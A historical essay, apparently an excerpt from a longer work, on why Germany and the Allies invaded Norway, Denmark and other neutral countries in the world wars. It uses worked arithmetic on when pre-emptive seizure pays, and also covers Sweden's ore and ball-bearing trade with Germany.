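German fear of an Allied move into the Low Countries was mostly mistaken, because the Allies planned to enter only after a German attack. The fear was better founded in Norway, where both sides spent the winter of 1939–40 planning landings and had ships at sea at the same time in April 1940.

A belligerent that fears its enemy may invade a neutral country for denial or pre-emption. Denial means taking territory so that the enemy cannot use it, and pre-emption means moving in because the invader expects the enemy to do so soon. A government may have a reason for denial for years and never act on it. That reason can exist even if the enemy isn't planning to send troops, since the enemy may already be getting something valuable from the neutral through trade. Pre-emption has a deadline, and the reason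 for it disappears if the enemy calls off its move. It also requires secrecy, which leaves no time to ask the neutral to cooperate or to check whether the fear is justified.

The Nuremberg judges drew a similar line. In the part of their judgment reproduced by PHDN, they applied a rule from the *Caroline* case, a nineteenth-century dispute between Britain and the United States. It allows a state to take preventive action on foreign soil only if its need for self-defence is instant and overwhelming and leaves no time to deliberate. They concluded that Germany did not plan its attack on Norway to forestall an imminent Allied landing, but at most to prevent an Allied occupation at some later date, which would be denial.

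### Why Narvik mattered

Germany's steel industry depended on iron ore from northern Sweden. Ships collected it at Luleå, on the Baltic, except from about December to April, when ice closed the port. Trains then carried the ore across the mountains to Narvik, a Norwegian port that does not freeze. From there, German ships took it south through the Leads, the channel between the Norwegian coast and the islands that line it. Nearly all of this route lay in Norwegian territorial waters, where British warships could not lawfully stop them.

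Estimates of Germany's imports of Swedish iron ore differ. Ziemke's *The German Decision To Invade Norway and Denmark*, a US Army history, puts them at about six million tons a year, half of it through Narvik. The British official history of the campaign, in ibiblio's *Norway and the War*, cites a German paper of February 1940 that counted on ten million tons that year, 2.5 million of them through Narvik. Britain's Ministry of Economic Warfare believed that Germany could not fight actively for more than a year without any Swedish ore. Closing Narvik alone would leave Germany a million tons short over the four winter months, which the ministry expected to cause "acute industrial embarrassment" rather than defeat.

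Norway's neutrality was therefore valuable to Germany. It protected the ore trade and let German ships use the Leads to slip past the British blockade and reach the Atlantic far to the north. Britain also gained from it, since Norwegian shipowners chartered their largest and most modern vessels to Britain in November 1939. But Britain wanted to stop the ore trade, so it was less content than Germany to leave things as they were.

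### Raeder's bases and Quisling's warning

On 2 September 1939 Germany promised to respect Norway's territory, provided Norway let no third power breach its neutrality. Hitler repeated the reassurance in a speech on 6 October, quoted by PHDN, and said Norway and Sweden had turned down German offers of non-aggression pacts because they did not feel threatened.

Three days before that speech, Grand Admiral Erich Raeder, the head of the German navy, had begun considering taking bases in Norway. *Extract from the Naval War Diary* (Raeder, 1939) records that he asked his staff which places would be suitable, whether Germany could take them by force, and whether joint pressure with Russia might be enough. His stated purpose was "improving fundamentally our strategic and operational position", and he did not mention a British threat. He was thinking of the first war, when the British blockade had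 shut the German fleet in the North Sea. Vice-Admiral Wolfgang Wegener had argued in a 1929 book that bases in Norway would have forced the British to move their blockade line much further west.

Raeder's staff was unenthusiastic. Germany had only 29 submarines suitable for the Atlantic, and a base at Trondheim would have long supply lines that Britain could easily attack. Seizing Trondheim would also end the protection that neutral Norwegian waters gave German shipping. The army's chief of staff said the terrain and poor communications made an operation almost impossible, and that supplying it would bring submarine building to a halt. Raeder nevertheless raised the idea with Hitler on 10 October. Hitler agreed to consider it but did little for two months because he was busy with the attack on France and the Low Countries.

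Raeder did not take the matter up again until 25 November. By then he was also arguing from fear, and he told his staff that Britain might seize a base in Norway if Germany attacked the Netherlands. On 30 November the Soviet Union attacked Finland. Britain and France wanted to help the Finns, and the practical way to reach them was through Norway and Sweden.

On 11 December Raeder met Vidkun Quisling, a former Norwegian war minister who led a small party modelled on the Nazis. Quisling claimed that the Norwegian government had secretly agreed to let Britain occupy the country, and offered to take power and call in German troops. Raeder's *Report of the Commander in Chief of the Navy to the Führer* (1939) records that he told Hitler this the next day. Raeder warned that Quisling might be serving his own party's interests, but insisted that Norway must not come under British control, because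 this could decide the war. He also admitted that a German occupation would provoke severe fighting at sea, and that the navy was not yet ready for it.

Quisling's claim was false. The German legation in Oslo did not believe it, although its naval attaché did. Hitler saw Quisling on 14 December and ordered a study of how Germany could take Norway. According to a Nazi Party report that the Nuremberg judges cited, reproduced by PHDN, he told Quisling that he would prefer Scandinavia to stay neutral but would have to act if the enemy tried to extend the war. The planners soon stopped relying on Quisling's followers because they suspected he had exaggerated their strength.

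Several senior officers still wanted to leave Norway alone. On 1 January 1940 the chiefs of staff of the army and of the armed forces agreed that a neutral Norway was in Germany's interest unless Britain threatened that neutrality. In mid-January the naval staff again advised against an invasion, and Raeder agreed that the existing situation was the best solution. But according to the navy's war diary, he firmly believed that Britain intended to occupy Norway soon.

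### The Allied plans

Britain did have plans for Norway, although Quisling was wrong about what they were. In September 1939 Winston Churchill, then the minister in charge of the navy, asked the Cabinet to mine the Leads to force the ore ships out to sea. His memoirs, republished by Distributed Proofreaders Canada (2019), reprint a memorandum of 16 December in which he argued for this again. He proposed to ignore Norway's legal rights for a time because Britain was fighting for the freedom of small countries, and wrote that "Small nations must not tie our hands". He thought Britain would gain more than it lost if Germany responded by invading Scandinavia, because the British navy could then take Narvik, Bergen and other points on the coast.

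The Cabinet refused on 22 December. On 6 January Britain asked Norway and Sweden to accept British naval operations in Norwegian waters, and both objected. In *Mr S.M. Bruce, High Commissioner in London, to Mr R.G. Menzies*, Bruce (1940) told the Australian prime minister that the Cabinet was having second thoughts because closing Narvik would trouble Germany without seriously harming it, and because Norway might feel compelled to resist by force.

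The war in Finland gave the Allies a better pretext. On 5 February 1940 the Supreme War Council of British and French leaders approved an expedition for mid-March. Its official purpose was to help the Finns, and two or more brigades would go to the Finnish front. But the main force would land at Narvik and follow the railway through the Swedish mines to Luleå. Five British battalions would take Trondheim, Bergen and Stavanger further south. Britain expected to commit about 100,000 men in the end, and France perhaps 50,000.

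The plan depended on Norwegian and Swedish consent. Both governments refused transit in early March, but on 12 March the Cabinet approved a landing to test how firm the opposition on the beaches would be. The troops were to use force only in self-defence and to give up if serious fighting broke out. Finland made peace with the Soviet Union that night, and the Allies stood their forces down.

A new French government under Paul Reynaud revived the idea. On 28 March the Supreme War Council agreed to mine the Leads, an operation Churchill named Wilfred. The planners expected that this might provoke Germany, and they kept ready a second operation, Plan R.4, in which Allied troops would occupy Narvik and the southern ports if the Germans landed in Norway or clearly intended to. The mining was due on 5 April, but a quarrel with the French over a scheme to float mines down the Rhine delayed it until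 the morning of 8 April.

### The decision to invade

On 14 February the *Altmark*, a German supply ship carrying about 300 captured British sailors, entered Norwegian waters on its way home. Norwegian naval officers suspected it had prisoners on board but let it continue. Two days later the British destroyer *Cossack* followed it into a fjord, and the British freed the prisoners despite protests from the crews of two Norwegian torpedo boats. To the British government, this seemed to prove that Norway could not keep German ships from misusing its waters. Hitler concluded that Britain no longer meant to respect Norwegian neutrality. On 19 February he ordered faster planning for the invasion, and two days later he offered the command to General Nikolaus von Falkenhorst, who had served in the German intervention in Finland in 1918.

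Hitler's directive of 1 March gave the operation three aims, which were to prevent British encroachment in Scandinavia and the Baltic, to secure the Swedish ore, and to give the German navy and air force a wider base for attacking Britain. In early March he expected an Allied landing at any moment, and on the 3rd he demanded that his forces be able to land in northern Norway by about 17 March. The Allied expedition was due at almost the same time, so at that point both sides were racing to land first.

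German officers saw that the peace in Finland had ended the race. The naval staff noted on 23 March that it expected no large British move into Norwegian waters for the time being. On 26 March Raeder told Hitler that the danger of an Allied landing was no longer acute. He thought Britain would probably attack German trade in neutral waters first, hoping that Germany's reaction would justify a landing. The Allies were about to decide on something close to this. But Raeder believed Germany would have to occupy Norway sooner or later, and the navy had stopped its other operations to prepare. After 15 April the nights would be too short to hide the ships. On 2 April Hitler set the landings for 9 April.

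General Alfred Jodl, Hitler's chief of operations, wrote in his diary on 13 March that Hitler was still looking for an excuse to invade. Hitler also refused to negotiate with Norway beforehand because the Norwegians might call for help.

### Fear or bases?

The German government told Norway on the morning of the invasion that it was acting only to protect the country. In the Nuremberg Trials Project's *German Ultimatum (Memorandum) to the Norwegian and Danish Governments* (1940), it claimed to have conclusive evidence that Britain and France would seize parts of Scandinavia within days. It promised not to use Norwegian territory as a base against Britain unless Allied measures forced it to. Yet gaining better positions for attacking Britain was one of the three aims Hitler had set on 1 March.

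The Nuremberg judges rejected the defence. They accepted, from documents that Germany later captured, that the Allied plans were real, but found in a passage reproduced by PHDN that these "were not the cause of the German invasion". In their view, Germany wanted bases and had prepared to take them long before the Allied plans took shape. ibiblio's official history gives fear more weight, concluding that Hitler saw the occupation mainly as a preventive measure and effectively decided on it because of the *Altmark*. Ziemke also takes the fear seriously, although he doubts that Hitler knew of the specific plans of late March. Hitler would hardly have risked most of his navy off Norway if he had known that the British fleet would be operating there too. The mines of 8 April cannot have caused the invasion, because the Germans had sent off their first supply ships on 3 April and their warships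 by midnight on the 6th.

The order of events suggests that Raeder wanted bases from the start, but that fear of a British landing persuaded Hitler. When Raeder was mainly offering him submarine bases in October, Hitler did nothing. He ordered a study after he heard that the British might land in Norway, and hurried it after the *Altmark* incident. By then, Quisling also seemed to offer an easy success, and bad weather had postponed the attack in the west, so Hitler could consider Norway first.

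By late March the immediate threat of an Allied landing in Norway had passed, and Hitler's own naval staff had told him so. He went ahead with the invasion because he thought the Allies would try again, and because the plan was ready and the nights were getting shorter. This made the invasion an act of denial, meant to keep the Allies from taking Norway later. If he had launched the same operation between 3 and 12 March, he would have had a good case for calling it pre-emption.

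### April to June 1940

The Germans intended to seize every important port before Norway could mobilise. Norway had a wartime strength of 90,000 men on paper, but only about 16,000 under arms. Its six divisions assembled in different parts of the country, so an invader who held the main towns could prevent most of the army from forming. The Germans put 8,850 soldiers on fast warships, and ships disguised as merchant vessels carried their equipment ahead of them. Six German divisions were to follow, with more than 1,200 aircraft in support, over half of them transports.

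On 6 April the British received a report, through a neutral diplomat in Copenhagen, that ten German ships would land a division at Narvik on the night of the 8th. They did not believe that Germany could reach so far north. British aircraft sighted part of the German fleet on the 7th. When the British learned on the 8th that the fleet was at sea, the Admiralty recalled the force laying mines, and the Allies abandoned Plan R.4, whose troops were due to sail that day.

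The Germans achieved surprise everywhere except at Oslo, where coastal guns and torpedoes sank their newest heavy cruiser, the *Blücher*. The delay let the government escape inland, and it chose to fight. Britain and France landed troops within a week, but the Germans drove them out of central Norway by early May. At Narvik the British navy destroyed all ten German destroyers that had brought the landing force, and Hitler nearly ordered the regiment there to cross into Sweden and accept internment. The Allies left Narvik in June because France was collapsing, and the Norwegian army surrendered a day after the last Allied troops sailed.

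Ziemke counts 1,317 Germans killed and 2,375 lost at sea or missing. The British lost 1,869 men on land and more than 2,500 at sea, the Norwegians 1,335, and the French and Poles 530. At the end of June the German navy had one heavy cruiser, two light cruisers and four destroyers fit for action, which mattered that summer, when Hitler was considering an invasion of Britain.

Two German experts later argued that Germany need not have invaded. General Walter Warlimont, who had worked under Jodl, thought that the Allies would have had to abandon any foothold in Norway once Germany attacked in the west, and that Germany could then have taken the country more easily. The historian Walther Hubatsch reached much the same conclusion. The British official historian thought that any Allied intervention with the forces then available would have ended more or less calamitously. Germany secured its ore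 route and gained useful bases for attacking the convoys to Russia. But the northern fronts, including Finland, eventually tied down more than half a million men, and Hitler kept expecting an Allied invasion of Norway that never came.

### Denmark

Germany invaded Denmark on the same day, mainly because it lay on the way to Norway. The planners wanted the two airfields at Aalborg, near the northern tip of Jutland, so that aircraft could refuel and protect the sea route to Norway. Raeder had asked about a base in the same region as early as 3 October. The first planning staff assumed that Germany could get the bases by diplomatic pressure and the threat of occupation. Falkenhorst's staff did not want to depend on that, and at the end of February Hitler agreed to occupy all of Denmark.

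Denmark had about 14,500 troops. Germany invaded with two divisions and a motorised brigade, with landings on the islands, and the Danish government surrendered within hours. Counts of the Danish dead range from 16 to 26.

Germany could not claim that it invaded Denmark to pre-empt another power. The Nuremberg judges noted that the defendants never suggested any other belligerent had planned to occupy Denmark, and that nobody had ever offered an excuse for the invasion. Germany wanted Denmark's airfields, and the country was easy to conquer. Denmark had done more than its neighbours to reassure Germany, and was the only Nordic state to accept a non-aggression pact with it in 1939, but this did not prevent the invasion because Germany was not acting out of fear of Denmark or of what the British might do there.

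In the first war Germany had not needed to occupy Denmark to get what it wanted. In August 1914 it asked whether Denmark would mine the Great Belt, a strait through which the British fleet could have entered the Baltic, and Denmark did so.

### When it pays to seize first

An example with invented numbers shows how two belligerents can both invade a neutral that neither wants. Suppose that seizing the country costs a belligerent 1, counting troops and lost trade. If the enemy seizes it first, the belligerent loses 5. If nobody goes in, it loses nothing. As before, p is the chance that the enemy will move. A belligerent that waits should expect to lose 5 × p, so it does better to seize the country first if

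5 × p > 1, or p > 1/5

This case of the rule for when invading a neutral is worthwhile assumes that the territory itself is worth nothing to the invader and only the enemy's possible use of it matters. Suppose the enemy faces the same losses. Both sides would prefer that neither invade, since each would then lose nothing instead of 1. Yet each will invade if it thinks the chance that the other will is above 20%.

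Small suspicions can add up to that. Suppose a government sees a 10% chance that its enemy wants the neutral country for its own sake. The expected loss from waiting is 0.5, so the government waits. After an incident at sea, it sees a further 15% chance that the enemy is now frightened enough to move first. The total is 25%, the expected loss from waiting rises to 1.25, and the government invades. The enemy can work this out too, so it has more reason to be afraid, even if it had no plans to invade before the incident.

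A neutral that can defend its own coast is less likely to be invaded pre-emptively. If its defences double the loss from seizing it, from 1 to 2, the chance of an enemy landing needed to justify invading first rises from 20% to 40%. If they would also defeat half of all enemy landings, the expected loss from a landing falls from 5 to 2.5, and the threshold rises to 80%. The defences also deter the enemy, so a landing becomes less likely. The estimated loss of 5 from the enemy's arrival might also be too high. Warlimont was in effect arguing that Germany could have thrown the Allies out of Norway later with modest losses. If the enemy's arrival would mean a loss of 2, and seizing the neutral a loss of 1, a belligerent should wait unless the chance of a landing is above 50%.

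Norway did deter the Allies, who had ruled out fighting their way in. The prospect of armed resistance was one reason the British Cabinet hesitated in January. But this did not reassure Germany, because German planners assumed in early 1940 that Norway would hardly resist a British landing. Two Norwegian torpedo boats had failed to stop the *Cossack*, and in its memorandum of 9 April Germany cited the weakness of Norwegian forces as a reason for stepping in. To lower p, a neutral has to convince each belligerent that it would resist the other and could do so effectively.

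The example assumes that both sides prefer the neutral to remain as it is. In January 1940 this was roughly true of Germany but not of Britain, which was harmed by Norwegian neutrality as long as the ore ships kept sailing. Churchill even thought that a German invasion would help the Allies, so as he saw it, Britain had no large loss to avoid by going first. Germany had good reason to expect that Britain would keep trying to change the situation. Norway could have eased British pressure by closing the Leads, as it had done with mines off part of its coast in the autumn of 1918, also under Allied pressure. But Germany was close to defeat in 1918, and in 1940 the same step would have removed much of its reason to leave Norway alone.

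### Neutrals the Allies entered

Britain, France and their partners also entered neutral countries without permission in both wars. In some cases, but not all, they did so mainly because they feared the enemy would get there first.

In 1915 the Allies wanted Greece mainly as a route to Serbia, which Germany and Austria-Hungary were about to attack with Bulgaria's help. They planned to land troops at the port of Salonica and send them north. *Access Denied?*, a study of how neutral governments decide whether to admit foreign troops, traces the talks through British archives. In August 1914 Prime Minister Eleftherios Venizelos had offered the Allies all of Greece's military resources, and Britain had politely put him off. By autumn 1915 Britain wanted access, but King Constantine, whose wife was the German emperor's sister, insisted on neutrality. The Greek government gave contradictory answers,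 sometimes on the same day. A British official warned that Britain would consider a blockade if Greece tried to disarm the troops or obstruct the landing, and the Greek cabinet replied that it could not reach a decision.

The Greek government's indecision let the Allies land in October 1915 without authorisation. They came too late to save Serbia, but they stayed for the rest of the war. German and Bulgarian troops entered north-eastern Greece in 1916. The Allies blockaded the country, fought Greek troops in Athens that December, and forced King Constantine to abdicate in June 1917. Greece then joined the war on their side.

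Iceland in 1940 is a much clearer case of denial. It shared a king with Denmark, and after the German invasion Britain worried that Germany would use the island to attack Atlantic shipping. Iceland refused an invitation to join the Allies and declared that it would stay neutral. On 10 May about 750 British marines landed in Reykjavik. Iceland had no army, and its government protested but asked people to treat the soldiers as guests. The British promised to leave after the war and not to interfere in Iceland's affairs. In July 1941 American troops began to take over from the British with the Icelandic government's agreement, although the United States was still formally neutral.

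The British probably overestimated the chance of a German landing. Hitler had his staff study one that summer, when the British were already there, and the navy doubted that it could keep a garrison supplied. But with numbers like those in the example, even a small chance was enough reason to invade, because seizing an undefended island took Britain very little effort, while German bases in the middle of the Atlantic could have done enormous harm.

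In August 1941 Britain and the Soviet Union invaded Iran, after objecting to the number of Germans working there and demanding that Iran expel them. A pro-German coup in neighbouring Iraq that April had made a German threat to Iran more plausible, but the German army was still in Ukraine, hundreds of miles away. The Allies also had a strong motive to control the railway from the Persian Gulf to the Caspian Sea, which was one of the few routes for sending supplies to the Soviet Union, and Britain wanted to protect its oilfields. Iranian resistance lasted only a few days, and the shah, Reza Pahlavi, abdicated in September. In a treaty of January 1942, both powers agreed to leave within six months of the end of the war. Soviet troops stayed until May 1946, and left only after Iran had complained to the United Nations.

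The Allied occupation of Portuguese Timor, the eastern half of an island north of Australia, comes closest to pre-emption. Japan had entered the war on 7 December 1941 and was advancing quickly through South-East Asia. On 17 December, some 400 Dutch and Australian soldiers landed in the territory against the governor's protest. Neutral Portugal agreed to send troops to replace them, but Japan invaded on the night of 19 February 1942, before those troops arrived. The Allies had guessed Japan's next move correctly but had sent too few soldiers to stop it. Japan justified its landing by the Allied presence, although it was attacking the Dutch half of the island at the same time. The Australians fought on as guerrillas for about a year with help from the Timorese, and the Japanese took reprisals against villages. Estimates of the Timorese dead in the war range from 40,000 to 70,000.

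Aggressor states are not the only ones that violate neutrality. Germany and Italy occupied only seven of the twelve European neutrals that lost their territory in the second war, and the Allies also occupied two neutral territories outside Europe, Iran and Portuguese Timor. The Soviet Union, which had attacked Finland and occupied the Baltic states six years earlier, supplied one of the four main judges at Nuremberg who condemned Germany for invading Norway.

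There is still evidence for a weaker version of the claim. Britain took seven months to lay the mines that Churchill had asked for in September 1939, and the Foreign Office's legal objections and worry about American opinion caused much of the delay. Hitler spent some days in March looking for a justification, but went ahead without one. British occupation was also much milder than German occupation, and Iceland became a fully independent republic in 1944 while Allied troops were still there.

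But legal scruples were only part of the reason the Western Allies held back. They gave up on entering Norway and Sweden in March 1940, when they expected both to resist. They did go into Iceland, which could not resist, and Greece, whose leaders disagreed about whether to resist. In Iran they were willing to fight an army they knew to be weak.

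## Buying or seizing resources: Sweden

Sweden owned the iron ore that drew Britain and Germany into Norway, but neither invaded Sweden. Britain had planned to land at Narvik and follow the railway to the mines. Germany held Norway and Denmark from 1940 and could have attacked from both. Yet the Swedish government kept control of its territory throughout the war and sold ore to Germany until late 1944.

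Whether a resource endangers its owner depends partly on who is buying it. Germany bought most of Sweden's ore, and an invasion would have put that supply at risk, so Germany had a reason to leave Sweden alone. In the comparison of gains and costs, the ore therefore counted towards U, the value of a neutral's trade. Britain bought far less and cared about the ore mainly because Germany was getting it, which gave Britain a reason to send troops in.

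### Ore exports by year

*The Economics of Neutrality* (2011), by Golson, who also wrote VoxEU's column on the neutrals, shows from German steel industry records that Germany got 39% of its iron from Swedish ore in 1938. The tonnages below are Sweden's share multiplied by Germany's total supply, and they count only the iron in the ore.

| Year | Swedish ore exports to Germany (million kronor, current prices) | Iron from Swedish ore (million tons) | Share of German iron supply |
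|---|---|---|---|
| 1938 | 143 | 5.4 | 39.3% |
| 1939 | – | 6.2 | 41.2% |
| 1940 | 131 | 5.3 | 39.5% |
| 1941 | 161 | 5.0 | 26.9% |
| 1942 | 144 | 4.2 | 23.2% |
| 1943 | 189 | 5.6 | 27.5% |
| 1944 | 84 | 2.6 | 23.9% |

Swedish ore was about 60% iron, so these figures imply about nine million tons of ore in 1938 and ten million in 1939. The British estimate of 22 million tons for 1938 in *Access Denied?* probably covers Germany's ore imports from all countries.

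In December 1939 Sweden promised Britain that it would keep the value of its exports to Germany at or below the 1938 level, and promised orally to limit its iron ore exports there. Measured by weight, it roughly kept the ore promise in every full year of the war except 1943. The fall of Norway left Sweden with more than two million tons of ore a year that the Allies could no longer collect. Germany pressed for more ore, but Sweden did not send Germany all of this extra ore.

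Germany got the ore cheaply. A German study of 1935–36 put the cost of making a ton of pig iron from Swedish ore at 42 Reichsmarks plus about 4 in tax, compared with 97 from German ore. Golson estimates that Germany saved up to 1.9 billion Reichsmarks during the war by using Swedish ore. This estimate is probably too high, because it assumes that poor German ore was the only alternative, and from the summer of 1940 Germany also controlled the mines of Lorraine.

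### How much Germany depended on the ore

Sir Ralph Glyn, a wartime member of the British Parliament, later claimed that stopping the ore trade would have "resulted in an immediate ceasefire", according to The Local's *It's been 75 years since the end of the Second World War* (2020). Historians have argued about weaker versions of this claim since the 1960s. Rolf Karlbom argued in 1965 that German armaments depended heavily on Swedish ore. Jörg-Johannes Jäger replied in 1967 that Karlbom had overrated the ore's importance, and Alan Milward concluded the same year that Sweden could not have stopped the war by withholding it. Martin Fritz supported Milward in a 1973 book, which found that the German steel industry needed Sweden less as the war went on.

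Considering the years separately resolves part of the disagreement. In the spring of 1940, Swedish ore supplied two-fifths of Germany's iron, and Germany could not have replaced it quickly. Germany then conquered Lorraine and Luxembourg. By 1941, territories it had annexed or occupied supplied 46% of its iron, and Sweden's share had fallen to 27%.

Even then, a cut would have caused more trouble than the share suggests. Lorraine ore held only about half as much iron per ton, so railways had to move more of it and furnaces burned more coke to make the same amount of steel. Gilmour (2025) points out in *Justifiable caution*, a reassessment of Swedish wartime policy, that German works had also adapted their methods to Swedish ore. Golson accepts Milward's view for the short term but thinks continued supplies of the ore mattered a great deal to Germany over several years.

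So an embargo would have hurt Germany most in the winter of 1939–40, though nobody has shown that it would have ended the war. Any estimate of its effect also has to allow for Germany's response. If Sweden had stopped selling, Germany would have urgently needed the mines and had no trade left to lose by invading.

### Ball-bearings

Ball-bearings reduce friction between moving parts, and aircraft engines, tanks and guns all need them. The Swedish company SKF dominated their production in Europe, exporting from Sweden and part-owning factories in Germany and Britain. In a 2012 article, *Did Swedish ball bearings keep the Second World War going?*, Golson estimated that SKF and its subsidiaries provided about 58% of Germany's supply and 31% of Britain's.

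Most of the German share came from VKF, SKF's subsidiary, whose main plants were at Schweinfurt in Bavaria. Exports from Sweden itself rose from 8 million kronor in 1939 to 46 million in 1943, well beyond what Sweden had promised Britain, but they made up at most about a tenth of German supply.

Sweden therefore had less power over Germany than the figure of 58% suggests. It could have withheld its own bearings and the machine tools that VKF needed to expand, but VKF's factories were in Germany and SKF did not run them. Golson writes in one passage of his thesis that an embargo would probably have altered the course of the war, and in another that it would merely have slowed the war effort. The second judgement fits his figures better. Germany would also have gained few extra bearings by conquering Sweden, because it already had VKF's factories.

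Britain also stood to lose bearings if Germany occupied Sweden. British manufacturers could make bearings from domestic steel, but these failed much more often, which forced the Royal Air Force to ground many planes.

### Why buying was better than seizing

An invasion would probably have interrupted the ore supply for some time. The northern mines, at Kiruna and Gällivare, lay above the Arctic Circle on a single electric railway, and a retreating army could easily have disabled them. In 1940 the British government told its officers to wreck the ore supply if the Germans drove them out, with or without Swedish help. In February of that year the Abwehr, Germany's military intelligence service, proposed a similar plan, Operation Eisberg, to sabotage the mines, railways and power supply if the Allies landed in Norway. Hitler rejected it because it might have given away his own plans for Norway,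 and preferred to ask Sweden later to guard the sites better. German planners knew how vulnerable the mines were, and Swedish engineers could have wrecked them at least as well as German agents.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose the ore is worth 10 a year to Germany, which pays 4 for it and so gains 6 a year. If Germany conquers Sweden, it no longer pays for the ore, but the invasion costs 5 and the garrison costs 2 a year. The Swedes wreck the mines, which produce nothing in the first year, half their usual output in the second and all of it from then on. Over three years, Germany gains 18 by buying. By conquest it gains 4, which is 15 in ore minus 5 for the invasion and 6 for the garrison. Conquest takes ten years to catch up with buying. If Germany captures the mines undamaged, however, it gains 19 in three years, slightly more than by buying.

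A government that expects a short war should therefore buy ore, unless it can take the mines by surprise or the owner stops selling. In 1941 the United States, Britain and the Dutch authorities cut off Japan's oil supply, and Japan soon invaded the oil-producing Dutch East Indies.

Being a good supplier does not always protect a country from attack. Germany was receiving large deliveries of Soviet grain and oil when it attacked the Soviet Union in June 1941. Hitler wanted to destroy the Soviet state and settle its land, which no trade agreement could give him. He had no comparable aim in Sweden, so the price and reliability of the ore could decide whether Germany bought it or seized it.

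The conquest of Norway made invading Sweden even less useful. German forces now stood between Britain and the mines, so p, the chance that Britain would seize the mines first, fell sharply. Most of the ore went out through Luleå and across the Baltic, which the British navy could not enter. In the second half of 1940 the port shipped ore at an annual rate of 11.2 million tons, though winter ice kept the actual yearly total lower. Germany also controlled the Skagerrak, the strait leading to the North Sea, so Sweden could no longer import coal from the west and had to trade ore for German coal.

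### Does conquest pay?

In *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996), the political scientist Peter Liberman argued that a ruthless conqueror can extract a great deal from an industrial country, contrary to the common belief that conquering a modern economy is bound to be unprofitable. Modern states already have efficient tax systems, workers need their wages, and an occupier can watch factories and railways with few troops. Much of his evidence comes from the German occupation of western Europe. By common estimates, France handed over more than a third of its national income to Germany in 1943.

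Sweden had much in common with the countries that Germany exploited successfully. It was industrial and well organised, and had only about six million people. Neighbouring Denmark kept supplying Germany with food under occupation. Under occupation, Swedish miners might have refused to work for a few months, but Liberman's cases suggest that most would have gone back.

But Liberman mainly asked whether an occupier takes out more than it spends on control. A belligerent thinking about invading a neutral has to compare conquest with the trade it already has. Germany had no trade with France to lose, because the two were already at war, whereas it was getting ore, bearings and the use of the railways from Sweden without a garrison. When Germany ran short of means to pay in the autumn of 1941, the Swedish government arranged about 200 million kronor in credits, roughly a fifth of the yearly trade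 between the two countries. American intelligence thought Germany used only 115 million of this, and Germany had repaid the money by November 1942.

Occupation would also have ended the oil shipments that the western Allies let through their blockade to Sweden, and Germany was short of oil itself. Liberman's argument might still apply to a Germany that had won the war and could wait for the returns, but during the war Germany needed its divisions elsewhere.

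### What Sweden conceded and refused

Sweden refused to let Allied troops cross to Finland in early 1940. Hermann Göring had warned Swedish officials at the end of 1939 that Germany would tolerate war supplies for Finland but would act if troops went through Sweden. Swedish ministers did not believe that the Allies could protect them, and British military papers show that planners also doubted that their own troops could hold the Luleå area for long. Sweden did let volunteers through if they travelled in small groups, without uniforms or weapons, and did not belong to the British armed forces.

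In April 1940 Germany asked Sweden for transit to supply its campaign in Norway. Hitler told a Swedish envoy that he had crushed two countries and would do the same to any that opposed him. Sweden still refused to carry German troops and arms while the Norwegians were fighting. But it had given the fighting as its reason, so it had no argument left when Norway surrendered in June, and it gave way. The prime minister, Per Albin Hansson, privately admitted that Sweden had departed from neutrality.

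The agreement of 8 July 1940 let German soldiers going on leave from Norway travel through Sweden by train. They made a little over a million journeys in each direction before Sweden ended the traffic in August 1943. Germany also sent war material through Sweden by rail. The route spared the soldiers a sea crossing within reach of British ships and aircraft, and it freed German ships for other work.

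Germany made a more serious request in June 1941, as it attacked the Soviet Union. It wanted to send a fully armed division of about 15,000 men, under General Erwin Engelbrecht, by rail from Norway to Finland to join the fighting. Hansson told his colleagues that the king might abdicate if they refused, though historians dispute whether the king threatened this. The cabinet agreed to let the division through and told Germany that this was an exception.

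The government kept to this when Germany asked for more troop transit and equipment later that year, and the Swedish commander-in-chief noted in December that Germany had not mentioned reprisals. Around the same time, Swedish officials listed thirteen favours to Germany for use in trade talks. These included naval escorts through Swedish waters, fuel and food depots in the north, and trucks and tents for the German army.

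Gilmour has found no evidence that Germany had a plan to invade Sweden in 1940 or to carry out its threats over the Engelbrecht Division. He calls the second threat a bluff. Sweden may therefore have been able to refuse more than it did, but its ministers couldn't know that at the time. Even Werner Dankwort, a senior German diplomat in Stockholm, knew only vaguely of his government's plans. After the war he told American interrogators that he had expected an attack on three occasions, including the two transit disputes. The refusals of late 1941 came when most of the German army was in Russia, so they are weak evidence that Sweden could have refused safely a year earlier.

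Sweden's concessions to Germany also risked provoking Britain. The Swedish cabinet worried that Britain would bomb the German trains. In July 1941 a German ammunition train blew up at Krylbo station. Gilmour attributes the explosion to British sabotage. The explosion caused extensive damage but killed no Swedes.

Sweden meanwhile let goods reach Britain through the German blockade. From 1941, British-organised ships carried bearings, machine tools and special steel from the Swedish coast to Britain, and aircraft carried smaller loads. Germany had not approved these exports. In return Sweden received petrol, much of it American, which Germany could not have supplied in sufficient amounts. Because Sweden remained useful to Britain even while German forces surrounded it, Britain was less willing to cut off Sweden's oil supply.

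Sweden's trade with Germany fell once Germany was losing. In September 1943 Sweden agreed with Britain and the United States to reduce its exports to Germany in 1944. Ore exports dropped from 189 million kronor in 1943 to 84 million in 1944. The Allies negotiated with SKF to buy up bearings that would otherwise have gone to Germany. In August 1944 Allied planners proposed threatening to bomb and mine the southern Baltic, so that Sweden could withdraw its ships without seeming to yield to foreign pressure. That month Sweden stopped insuring ships bound for German ports.

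Critics such as the historian Paul Levine say that Sweden should have acted sooner, because after 1943 the German threat was more apparent than real. Gilmour replies that they consider only the odds of a German invasion and overlook the harm that bombing or fighting would have done to Swedish civilians. His case is stronger for 1943 than for 1944, when German forces were retreating in both east and west.

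### Rearmament and the German plans

Sweden began the war with a poorly equipped army and almost no plans for defending against an attack from Norway. It raised military spending steeply from 1936 to 1942. By July 1943 its conscript army had reached 367,000 men. The air force stayed weak, which left Stockholm and the other cities exposed to bombers. British and other observers estimated that Sweden could hold out for one to three months.

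The trade helped Sweden strengthen its army. Swedish negotiators told both sides that a strong Swedish army was in their interest because it would keep the other side out, and they used this argument to win larger quotas of fuel and materials. Sweden therefore used the value of its exports to raise C, the cost of entry.

The government also used mobilisation as a signal. In March 1941, after British raids on northern Norway, it mobilised 130,000 conscripts to show Germany that it would resist a British landing. It did not mobilise for the Engelbrecht Division's transit, to show Germany that it would let the trains through.

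In February 1942 German troops gathered in Norway near the Swedish border, and Sweden mobilised again because it feared an attack. The build-up probably had more to do with Britain. Hitler was sending ships and men to Norway to prevent a British landing, which he believed would put pressure on Sweden to change sides and could be decisive for the war. Germany did not invade Sweden.

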